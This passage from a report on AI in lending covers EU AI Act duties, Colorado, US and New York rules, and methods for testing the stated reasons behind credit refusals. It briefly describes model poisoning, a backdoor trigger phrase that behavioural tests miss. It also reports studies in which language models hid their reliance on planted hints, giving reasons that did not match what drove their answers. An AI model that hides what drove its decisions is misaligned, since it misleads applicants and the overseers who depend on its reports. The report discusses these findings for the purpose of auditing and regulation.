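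Two phrases in Annex IV come close to covering model internals. The file must describe the "general logic" of the system and its algorithms, and "the relevance of the different parameters". A scorecard's developer can meet both requirements by printing the scorecard. A language model's developer might describe the general logic by saying only that the software puts the application into a template, the model predicts the next token, and the software reads off the answer. A reader could not tell from that description whether the model refused everyone from one neighbourhood.

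"Parameters" in Annex IV could mean two things. Elsewhere the Act counts weights among a model's parameters, as the law firm Steptoe's guide *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) notes in describing the exemption for open models. In that sense, the developer would have to explain the relevance of billions of numbers. But the EU's Digital Services Act uses "main parameters" for the criteria by which a platform chooses what to recommend. If Annex IV follows that usage, the developer would list criteria such as income and debts and state how much each one counts.

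The second meaning is more workable, but it still requires experiments, because a developer cannot otherwise truthfully say how much the neighbourhood counts in a language model. The developer could run them on altered applications without examining the model's internals. The phrase's position among the design specifications counts against both readings, because it suggests that the legislators were thinking of choices people made in advance rather than what the model learned from its data.

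### Logs

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the time of each use and any input data that led to a match.

For lending, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. A log entry with only a file number, a time and the word "deny" would record an event, but nobody could rerun the nurse's application without the exact text, model version and settings. The log doesn't need to include the activations, because anyone with the weights can recompute them from the text.

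Developers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. A dispute over a mortgage can easily start later than that. By comparison, US lenders must generally keep consumer credit applications for 25 months under Regulation B. A European bank that wants to defend its refusals should agree with its supplier to keep the logs for longer.

### Instructions that let the bank interpret the output

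Article 13 covers what the bank receives. The developer must design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its accuracy, what could reduce that accuracy, the known risks, and how to collect and read the logs. When appropriate, the instructions must include performance for specific groups. Where applicable, they must describe the system's capacity "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output".

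The Act does not define "interpret". In a narrow sense, the bank can interpret an output if it knows what the output means and how often such outputs are wrong. For example, it would know that a score of 82 means an estimated 82% chance of default and that such estimates are usually within five points. In a wider sense, the bank must also know why this applicant scored 82.

The text gives more support to the narrow sense. Article 13 lists information for interpreting an output separately from information for explaining it, so the two words presumably differ in meaning. Under the same article, the degree of transparency should allow developers and deployers to meet their obligations in Section 3 of the same chapter. That section includes a deployer's duties to monitor the system and assign people to oversee it, but the applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, under Article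 86. A bank therefore can't simply argue that its supplier must give it whatever it needs to answer the nurse.

Even the narrow sense rules out some designs, such as loan software that returns only the word "deny". A loan officer using it cannot tell which refusals were close enough to deserve a second look, so the developer would struggle to show that the officer can interpret the output.

Engineers tend to read the article more broadly. A practical guide, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, links explainability techniques to the general transparency duty and to the instructions on explaining and interpreting outputs. It presents them as aids to compliance rather than as requirements of the article.

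### Human oversight and accuracy

Article 14 requires the developer to build and supply the system so that people can oversee it. The people the bank assigns to oversee it must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies correct interpretation of outputs as one of the article's key requirements.

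Article 14 adds that overseers should interpret the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". This is the closest Articles 11 to 15 come to describing interpretability research. But "for example" makes the tools optional, and "available" could mean available to the bank, to the developer or to science in general. If it means available to the bank, a developer that has built no such tools has none to hand over.

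A developer can test whether oversight works by giving loan officers a batch of applications in which some of the model's answers are wrong, and counting how many of the errors they catch. The article doesn't require this test, but it would be better evidence than a training certificate.

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum figures. The developer chooses the metrics, runs the tests and declares the results in the instructions. These tests measure behaviour, and a system can do well on them by relying on factors it shouldn't use. If loan defaults are more common in some neighbourhoods, a model that lowers applicants' scores for living there may be more accurate than one that doesn't.

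The cybersecurity part of Article 15 is more demanding. It requires the developer to take measures against attacks, including "model poisoning", in which someone tampers with a pre-trained component. A poisoned model might approve any application that contained a particular phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase could run thousands of ordinary applications and see nothing wrong, so examining the model's internals might reveal tampering that behavioural tests miss.

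### The new timetable and the missing standards

These duties were set to apply to the uses listed in Annex III, including credit and hiring, from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The duties apply from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are regulated products or safety components of them.

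The postponement also covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it leaves open the dispute over whether Article 86 already applies.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If the software company sells its product to one European lender before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type and model to others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays unchanged. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. The recitals do not specify whether replacing the language model inside the software is a significant change. Replacing it can change which applicants the system refuses, so a cautious developer would assume that it is.

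The legislators blamed the delay partly on late standards. A harmonised standard is a technical specification that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, the Commission had proposed to make the start of the high-risk rules depend on the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore apply even if the standards are late again.

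The standards bodies' draft on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, is the most likely source of a working definition of "interpret". A developer with no harmonised standard to follow must describe in detail in its technical file how it met each requirement. The description could include experiments on the model's internals, but an authority would have no agreed benchmark for judging them.

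*EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported that the delay relieved banks. But *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that legislators postponed the demands without reducing them.

For anyone preparing audit evidence, Raposo is largely right. The key phrases in Articles 13 and 14 are as vague as before, and sixteen more months will help only if standards or guidance clarify them. But the legislators also amended Article 25, which covers the duties of companies in the supply chain to one another. The amendment could matter to a bank that needs access to another company's model.

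### What the developer of a general-purpose model owes

The language-model company in the nurse's case also has duties, even if it doesn't know of the bank. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results. Companies whose models were already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

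There are two sets of documents. The fuller one, under Annex XI, goes on request to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. It covers the model's design and training, and Annex XI repeats the phrase about the relevance of the different parameters. The shorter one, under Annex XII, goes to companies that build the model into their own systems. It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable-use policy, architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data.

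Article 53 also says that this second set must give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The software company could cite that sentence if it needed to know how the model handles loan applications. The model company could answer that it can't document this because it has never tested the model on loan applications. A builder that believes a model company has broken the rules can complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) in July.

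Developers of free and open-source models need not produce either set of documents if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, unless the model poses systemic risk. A bank that uses such a model may get less documentation, but it can run its own experiments on the model's internals.

Fine-tuning complicates this. Suppose the software company trains the language model further on 50,000 old loan files. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that a company that modifies a model does not always become the provider of the resulting model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the usual threshold is a third of the computing power used to train the original, and training on 50,000 files would use far less. Orrick warns that nobody may then be responsible for updating the model's documentation.

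In lending, the technical file should fill much of that gap, because Annex IV requires the software company to describe how it modified a pre-trained model. But the model company's evaluations, and any experiments it ran on the model's internals before the fine-tuning, would describe different weights from the ones the bank uses.

### When a bank takes on a developer's duties

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. In the first case, a contract can allocate the duties differently.

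The last of these is easy to do by mistake. Suppose that, instead of using the software company, the bank subscribes to a general-purpose assistant and writes its own loan template. It has changed the assistant's purpose to credit scoring, so it is now responsible for the technical file, the logging, the accuracy tests and all the other duties, for a system whose internals it has never seen.

The original developer must then cooperate. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes, where relevant, technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation". The Act doesn't specify the kind of access. A bank could meet many testing needs by submitting altered applications through the ordinary interface. If it could show that it needed to record or replace activations, it could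 argue for deeper access. However, the developer need provide only the access that one could reasonably expect, and the Act also protects trade secrets here.

The developer can avoid this duty by clearly stating in its terms of use that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A bank that overlooks this sentence and makes the system high-risk takes on all the duties and has no right under this provision to the developer's help. Procurement staff should look for the sentence before anyone writes a template.

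For ordinary supply relationships, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the developer of the high-risk system and the model's supplier. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access the developer needs to comply, "based on the generally acknowledged state of the art". The duty applies even to open-source suppliers if they supply a general-purpose model.

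A software company could try to use that phrase to obtain experiments on the model's internals. The supplier would have a good reply, because *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field has no standardised way to audit its experiments. The paper cites two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. It is hard to call a method generally acknowledged when its practitioners are asking for rules on how to check it. The software company would do better to specify in the contract which experiments it wants than to rely on an argument about the state of the art.

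### Colorado's developer duties

Colorado's SB 26-189, which the Colorado General Assembly passed in May 2026, has a much shorter list. From 1 January 2027, a developer must give each deployer:

- a general statement of intended uses and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of data used in training, so far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations and risks, including circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
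- instructions for use, monitoring and, where applicable, human review;
- the information that the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to the people affected.

The developer may protect its trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for notices. It must also give notice, within a reasonable time, of updates likely to materially affect the system's outputs, including changes to model parameters or default settings. Both must keep compliance records for at least three years.

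The item on notices may matter most, because the Attorney General's August draft rules would require deployers to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision. If the final rules keep that requirement, a deployer could argue that the developer must supply whatever information the deployer reasonably needs to identify those reasons, which would be more than a list of training-data categories.

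The language-model company may have none of these duties. They apply only if the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system for consequential decisions. A company does not count as a developer if its component ends up in such a system without the company's actual knowledge. Once it learns of the use, it loses that exclusion, but it can still argue that it never offered the model for that purpose.

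SB 26-189 also defines the "meaningful human review" that people may request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not simply defer to the output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs, and "the principal factors used to generate the output". The deployer can meet this standard without obtaining source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

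The definition mentions categories of inputs separately, so the principal factors must be more than a list of inputs. The nurse's reviewer would need to know which parts of her application led to "deny". A developer can provide this in a few lines for a scorecard, but for a language model someone has to investigate, and the reason codes the model generated after "deny" are weak evidence.

The exception for weights limits what the developer has to disclose, but it doesn't stop the developer from using the weights to identify the factors and reporting the result. This is the clearest opportunity in any of these laws to use an experiment on internals, though a reviewer who received the results of well-chosen behavioural tests could probably meet the definition too.

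Colorado's liability rules give developers another reason to keep good evidence. If a decision leads to a discrimination claim, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to each one's share in the violation. A contract clause that shifts one side's liability to the other is generally void. A developer that met its documentation duties has more protection against liability for uses it never intended.

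### Bank supervisors, California and New York City

US bank supervisors hold banks responsible for their models through guidance rather than statute. SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011, shaped current practice. Under this guidance, people independent of a model's development should validate it by examining whether its design is conceptually sound, monitoring it in use, and comparing its outputs with later outcomes. For a lending model, the last step means checking how many approved borrowers defaulted.

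Under SR 11-7, a bank that buys a model should obtain evidence from the supplier of how the model was designed and tested. If the supplier won't reveal the code, the bank should rely more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, in which it changes the inputs and records how the output responds. For fifteen years, supervisors have accepted this behavioural test as a substitute for knowledge of a model's internals. An experiment on internals would fit best under conceptual soundness, as evidence that the model relies on sensible features of an application.

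The federal banking agencies issued revised guidance in April 2026 that appears not to cover generative AI. A bank that uses a language model for underwriting should ask its examiner what standard will apply before building a validation programme around either version of the guidance.

California requires businesses to assess the risks of using automated systems for significant decisions. The assessment must record the purpose, the personal information involved, the benefits, the possible harms and the safeguards. It must also describe the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations, and how the business will use the output. A business that was using a system before 2026 has until the end of 2027 to finish its first assessment. A developer must give its business customers the available facts they need for their own assessments. As with the access right, most mortgage data falls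 outside the rules.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower and more exact. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

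impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the tool advances 80 of 200 men and 45 of 150 women. Their selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample.

The law sets no minimum ratio. Federal enforcement guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but an employer with a ratio of 0.75 can publish it and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The ratio also can't show why fewer women advanced. The tool may have penalised something associated with women, or the women who applied may have had less of the experience the job required. An auditor could calculate the ratio from a spreadsheet of outcomes without seeing the model.

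### Which duties could call for evidence about internals

In the table, "documents" includes logs and other records.

| Duty | What ordinarily meets it | Wording that could reach internals |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 11 and Annex IV | Documents and signed test reports | "general logic"; "the relevance of the different parameters" |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Documents | None |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Documents, with figures from behavioural tests | "interpret"; "relevant to explain its output" |
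| AI Act, Article 14 | Documents, ideally with trials of the overseers | "interpretation tools and methods available" |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Behavioural tests | Protection against "model poisoning" |
| AI Act, Article 25 | Documents and access for testing | "targeted technical access" |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documents | The phrase about parameters, in the set for the AI Office |
| Colorado, developer documentation | Documents | Information needed for notices, if the final rules require principal reasons |
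| Colorado, meaningful human review | Documents and behavioural tests | "principal factors used to generate the output" |
| US model risk guidance (SR 11-7) | Documents and behavioural tests | Conceptual soundness |
| California risk assessment | Documents | The system's logic |
| New York City bias audit | Behavioural tests | None |

None of these duties mentions evidence about a model's internals, such as activations, circuits or causal tracing. Colorado's definition of human review does mention weights, but specifies that nobody has to disclose them. A developer may include an experiment on its model's internals in the technical file, and for a language model this may be the most direct support for a statement about what drives the output. But a developer that could support the same statement with behavioural tests would have a good argument that it had complied with the law.

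## Choosing evidence that answers each legal duty

The laws require explanations, reasons and documents but rarely specify how to support them, so the bank or the developer has to choose the evidence. This is easier if they first restate the duty as a claim that a record or an experiment could prove false. For example, a bank could replace "we explained the decision", which nobody can test, with "her debts and her short credit history were the principal reasons for the refusal", which would be false if another factor had contributed more.

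| Duty | A claim to test | What would disprove it | Least costly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of principal reasons (Regulation B) | Her debts and short credit history were the principal reasons | Another factor did more to produce the refusal | On a scorecard, compare points; otherwise, swap in an approved applicant's values and rerun the model |
| Explanation of the procedure applied (GDPR) | With €20,000 less debt, she would have got the loan | The model still refuses the altered application | One rerun |
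| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 11) | The documented version, template and settings produce the logged decisions | A rerun gives a different decision | Rerun a sample of logged applications |

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Suppose an applicant misses a scorecard's cut-off by 5 points. Compared with a typical approved applicant, she lost 32 points on credit utilisation and 8 on length of employment, but did better on other factors. Longer employment would have reversed the refusal, but a letter that gave employment as the only reason would omit credit utilisation, on which she lost four times as many points.

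### Models simple enough to read

With a scorecard, the calculation itself is the evidence. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, a paper from the US bank Wells Fargo, compare a refused applicant with an approved one. If the score is a weighted sum of the factors, factor k accounts for this much of the gap between them:

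contribution of k = bₖ × (refused applicant's value − approved applicant's value)

where bₖ is the factor's weight. The contributions add up exactly to the gap. The lender still has to choose the approved applicant, but it doesn't have to estimate anything.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high. If an explanation matched a complex model in every case, it could replace the model. An explanation of a model too complex to read must therefore be wrong in some cases. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody can tell whether a particular applicant is in the other 10%.

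An explanation can also predict a model's outputs well while relying on different factors from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the tool's scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that the tool depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the tool may have used only those.

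Rudin finds that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, structured factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules based on age, sex and prior offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per person. Mistakes are also more likely in long questionnaires. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of files will contain at least one.

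Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why simple models do so well. When outcomes are noisy, meaning that people with identical records can have different outcomes, many models predict about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. Loan defaults are noisy in this sense because illness or job loss can make a borrower with an excellent application default. Rudin makes an exception for language and images, where the right answer is seldom random and large neural networks dominate.

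A lender can check on its own data whether this holds. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that accuracy and readability conflict only when none of the accurate models is readable. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models lose accuracy where the outcome depends mainly on complicated combinations of factors. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), Billa, Orlandi and colleagues tested sixteen readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, which includes predicting default. A lender that finds one readable model inaccurate has therefore not shown that it needs an unreadable one.

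Other critics doubt that people understand a model just because they can read it. The subtitle of *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains* (2023) calls transparency "necessary but insufficient for comprehensibility". *Sibyl* (2021) studied screeners who used a risk model at work, and found that explanations often confused the screeners by citing factors with no clear bearing on risk. The choice of factors may matter more to such users than the type of model. Nair and colleagues object to models that sort values into bands, as most scorecards do, because two nearly identical applicants can fall on opposite sides of a band's edge and get different scores.

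*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues for approximate explanations of complex models, but only for scientific work, where a rough explanation can suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test. A refused applicant usually has only the decision letter and no way to test the explanation in it.

None of these replies gives a lender a reason to skip the readable model for a mortgage application made up of numbers. Rudin proposes banning unreadable models where a readable one performs as well. A milder rule she proposes would make organisations report how accurate the readable alternatives are. An auditor can ask for those accuracy figures even if no law requires them.

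### Feature scores

A lender that keeps a complex model can estimate how much each factor contributed to its output. The dominant method is SHAP, according to Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. It splits the output for one person into a baseline and a signed number for each factor:

output = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₘ

To find a factor's number, the method in principle adds the factors one at a time in every possible order and averages how much the output changes when that factor is added. LIME, an older method, makes many small changes to the application, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses that model's coefficients as the feature scores. Nair and colleagues point out that LIME describes the original model only for applications similar to the refused one, which is little help if the approved applicant is very different.

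They propose a variant of SHAP for adverse action notices called Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap, which replaces the refused applicant's values with those of one approved reference applicant. For a model with two factors, the first factor's contribution is:

½ × {[f(r₁, r₂) − f(a₁, r₂)] + [f(r₁, a₂) − f(a₁, a₂)]}

where f is the model's output, r marks the refused applicant's values and a the approved applicant's. The formula changes the first factor once with the second at its refused value and once at its approved value, then takes the average. With K factors the lender needs 2ᴷ runs of the model, or 1,024 for ten factors.

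Nair and colleagues tried this on simulated credit-card data for 50,000 customers. A neural network predicted each applicant's risk of default from ten factors, and anyone with a risk above 25% was refused. The reference applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor, had a predicted risk of 1.6%. One refused applicant had a predicted risk of 29.4%. The age of her credit history accounted for 59.5% of the gap between the two risks, and recent credit inquiries accounted for 31.2%.

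A second applicant, with a risk of 85.8%, had bad values on three measures of late payment, which accounted for 31.3%, 16.6% and 28.9% of the gap. Because these measures are highly correlated, Nair and colleagues also treated them as a single factor, which accounted for 75.7%, slightly less than the sum of the three. Sudjianto and Burakov warn that a group's score doesn't generally equal the sum of its members' scores, so lenders have to calculate it separately. They add that a lender can't tell from a high score for a group such as revolving credit whether to cite high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

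Critics have found more basic faults. Oh's survey includes experiments in which popular methods gave unstable explanations, and a proof that SHAP can do no better than random guessing at inferring how some neural networks behave. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) argues that such techniques are often too uncertain for the pass-or-fail tests regulators need.

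*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) objects that equally accurate models can rely on different factors, so feature scores are a poor guide to what causes default. This objection matters less for a notice, which has to describe the model the bank used. It would matter if the bank replaced its model but kept using explanations from the old one.

Some lenders may want a language model to turn the scores into a letter. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested three commercial language models on data from the online lender LendingClub. The models almost always reproduced the most important factors when the prompt supplied the ranking. Without it, their rankings generally matched the credit model's poorly. Van den Bulck and colleagues found that even with the correct scores in the prompt, language models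 made plausible but false statements about applicants. Certain values triggered these errors and were more common in some social groups, so the explanations were less accurate for those groups. A bank that automates its letters should therefore check the finished text against the scores.

### Three ways to measure faithfulness

A lender also has to check that the feature scores are accurate, because Regulation B requires accurate reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) reports that the CFPB withdrew both of its circulars on complex models in 2025, including the one on validating the methods that produce these scores. Researchers measure accuracy in ways that can give contradictory results.

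Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model did. Let s(x) be the model's score in favour of the decision it made, here a refusal, on application x. Shanklin and colleagues start from three measures:

- **Infidelity** = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])². Here I is a change to the application, and φ·I is the drop in the score that the feature scores predict for it. The measure squares the gap between the predicted and actual drops, then averages over many changes. Lower is better.
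- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only the named factors kept). If the named factors support the refusal without the others, little of the score disappears. Lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x with the named factors removed). If the refusal depended on the named factors, much of the score disappears. Higher is better.

They prove that each pair of measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a small invented model with four factors and a score of 20. Removing the factors one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign feature scores to the factors, and each explanation names the two with the highest scores:

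| Feature scores | Factors named | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. The explanation in the top row perfectly predicts the effect of removing any single factor, but the two factors it names give a score of only 1 out of 20 on their own. The model is also well-behaved, since adding a factor never lowers its score.

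Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a list of reasons can mean either that the decision depended on those factors or that those factors were enough to produce it. They rewrite eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that none of the eight is correct for every purpose, and that whoever uses one has to justify it by the explanation's claim, governing rules and purpose.

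### Debt or collateral as the reason for refusal

Suppose three things count against the nurse: high debts, a short credit history and a house worth little compared with the loan it secures. The bank reruns the model several times, keeping a different combination of these problems each time and replacing the rest with an approved applicant's values.

| Problems left in the application | Refusal score |
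|---|---|
| Debt, history and collateral | 1.0 |
| Debt | 0.6 |
| Collateral | 0.1 |
| Debt and history | 0.65 |
| History and collateral | 0.9 |

If the notice may name only debt or collateral, sufficiency favours debt, because keeping only the debt loses 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 of the score, while keeping only the collateral loses 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. Comprehensiveness favours collateral, because removing it lowers the score by 1.0 − 0.65 = 0.35, while removing the debt lowers it by only 1.0 − 0.9 = 0.1. Debt produces the most of the score by itself, but history and collateral together produce almost all of it without debt.

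The difference affects what the nurse should do next. If the bank refuses applications that score above 0.7, choosing a cheaper house would have got her the loan by lowering her score to 0.65, while paying off her debts would have lowered it only to 0.9. If the notice named only debt, she could spend years paying it off and still be refused. If the cut-off is 0.5, neither change by itself would have got her the loan, but her debt alone would have been enough for a refusal.

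With two reasons, the rankings reverse. History and collateral do better on sufficiency, because keeping only those two lowers the score by 0.1, compared with 0.35 for debt and history. Debt and history do better on comprehensiveness, because removing them lowers the score by 0.9, compared with 0.4 for history and collateral. The bank therefore can't safely leave out either debt or collateral. History belongs in the notice too, because adding it to weak collateral raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Regulation B's commentary suggests a limit of about four reasons, so the bank can name all three problems.

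That solution fails when a model has thirty factors and more than four of them matter. In that case, the bank should choose its measure before it sees any refusals and record the reason for its choice. Otherwise, it could pick a different measure for each applicant to produce the least embarrassing reasons.

### How one bank's procedure selects reasons

Shanklin and colleagues applied this analysis to the Wells Fargo procedure, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The procedure identifies the factors with the largest B-Shap contributions. In the nurse's case, it would rank debt above collateral by 0.125, regardless of the scores for the combinations missing from the table. This figure is the average of debt's 0.5 lead when each problem occurs alone and its 0.25 deficit when each is combined with a short history.

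The researchers show that the procedure is equivalent to maximizing a faithfulness measure. The measure replaces some of the refused applicant's factors with the approved applicant's, and records how far the score falls and what share of the named reasons was among the replaced factors. It repeats this for many sets of factors, weighted in a particular way, and correlates the two quantities. The procedure selects the notice with the highest correlation. The researchers then ask whether the law and the purposes of a notice support two of the choices built into this measure.

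The first choice is which approved applicant to use as the reference. A notice explains why the bank refused someone instead of approving her, and it should show her where she fell short. A reference applicant who only just qualified suits both purposes best, and one of the two methods in Regulation B's commentary uses such applicants. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but the one in their demonstration had a predicted default risk of 1.6%, far below the cut-off of 25%.

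The procedure's treatment of factors that act together is harder to justify. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, though neither does so alone. Late payments add 3 and credit inquiries add 2.5. B-Shap divides the joint effect equally, so history and utilisation get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would have lowered the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit bureau got that figure wrong, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it.

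Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone has the opposite fault. Suppose a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking assigns no blame to either. Shanklin and colleagues leave the question open. A lender can reduce the risk by using B-Shap to select the reasons, then checking whether changing any unnamed factor alone would have reversed the refusal. B-Shap already requires the model runs needed for this check.

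### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the application that would have reversed the result. Rudin's example is a letter telling an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rerunning the model once with the lower debt can test that claim, and no other evidence for this kind of claim is more direct or takes less work to get.

Rudin nonetheless thinks counterfactuals are generally not enough for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change differs from person to person. One applicant could repay $1,000 this month, while another might find it easier to ask for a smaller loan, and the software lacks the information to distinguish them. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only factors that the applicant can change. They also warn that a lender estimates its cutoff from data, so a change that barely meets the cutoff today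 may fall short after the next update. The lender's letter should therefore state that the applicant "would have" qualified, without promising that she will.

Changing one field at a time can also miss real reasons. With a cut-off of 0.5, the nurse's application still fails if the debt or the collateral is changed alone. A bank that tested only those changes might conclude that neither field mattered. Testing combinations of changes solves this for ten fields but is impractical for hundreds.

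With a language model, the bank must also keep the rest of the prompt fixed. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) notes that asking a model to write for an applicant instead of an underwriter can change the decision as well as the explanation. If the bank uses a different prompt to generate its explanations, it may be explaining a decision it didn't make.

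### The model's own stated reasons

The bank could ask the language model why it refused the nurse, or read its chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model generates before answering. Both take little effort, and the result is often persuasive. To test whether these explanations reveal what influenced an answer, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, check that it changes the answer, and count how often the model mentions the hint.

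*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason step by step acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which a model was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internals, but not its written steps, showed that it had worked backwards from the hint, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to arrive at 4.

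Newer results vary widely and depend on which text one reads. *Lie to Me* (2026) compared the thinking that models produce before answering with the answers that users see. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints 93.0% of the time in its thinking and 0.0% of the time in its answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8% and 5.3%. A bank that relies on stated reasons should keep the thinking text, if its supplier provides it. But mentioning a factor there doesn't prove that it changed the decision.

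A system's record of correct decisions doesn't make its stated reasons more trustworthy. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between faithful reasoning and correct answers, but unfaithfulness at the answer step increased with the model's uncertainty about the answer, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If lending decisions behave the same way, stated reasons will be least reliable for applicants near the cut-off, who could gain most from accurate ones.

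Cheng and colleagues trained a small language model for mortgages to write its reasoning and explanation before its prediction, to try to tie the reasons to the decision. Training raised its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.723 to 0.897, close to the scores of strong tree-based models. Loan professionals preferred its explanations to those of the untrained model. This shows that the explanations were useful to read, but not that the stated factors drove the predictions. The bank can treat the stated reasons as hypotheses and test them by changing the factors they mention and checking whether the decision changes.

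### When tracing adds something

Causal tracing is usually the most expensive of these methods because it requires access to the model's weights and people who know how to use them. Whether it is worth the cost depends mostly on what kind of input the model takes.

| System | Least costly evidence of the principal reasons | What tracing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | The applicant's points compared with a reference applicant's | Nothing |
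| Boosted trees or a neural network with ten fields | B-Shap and single changes, 1,024 runs in all | Nothing that the notice needs |
| Language model reading ten fields in a fixed template | The same runs, with each altered application in the template | Where in the model the effect arises, which may help a developer to repair it |
| Language model reading free text | Rewritten passages, which give only part of the answer | A possible test of what the model inferred |

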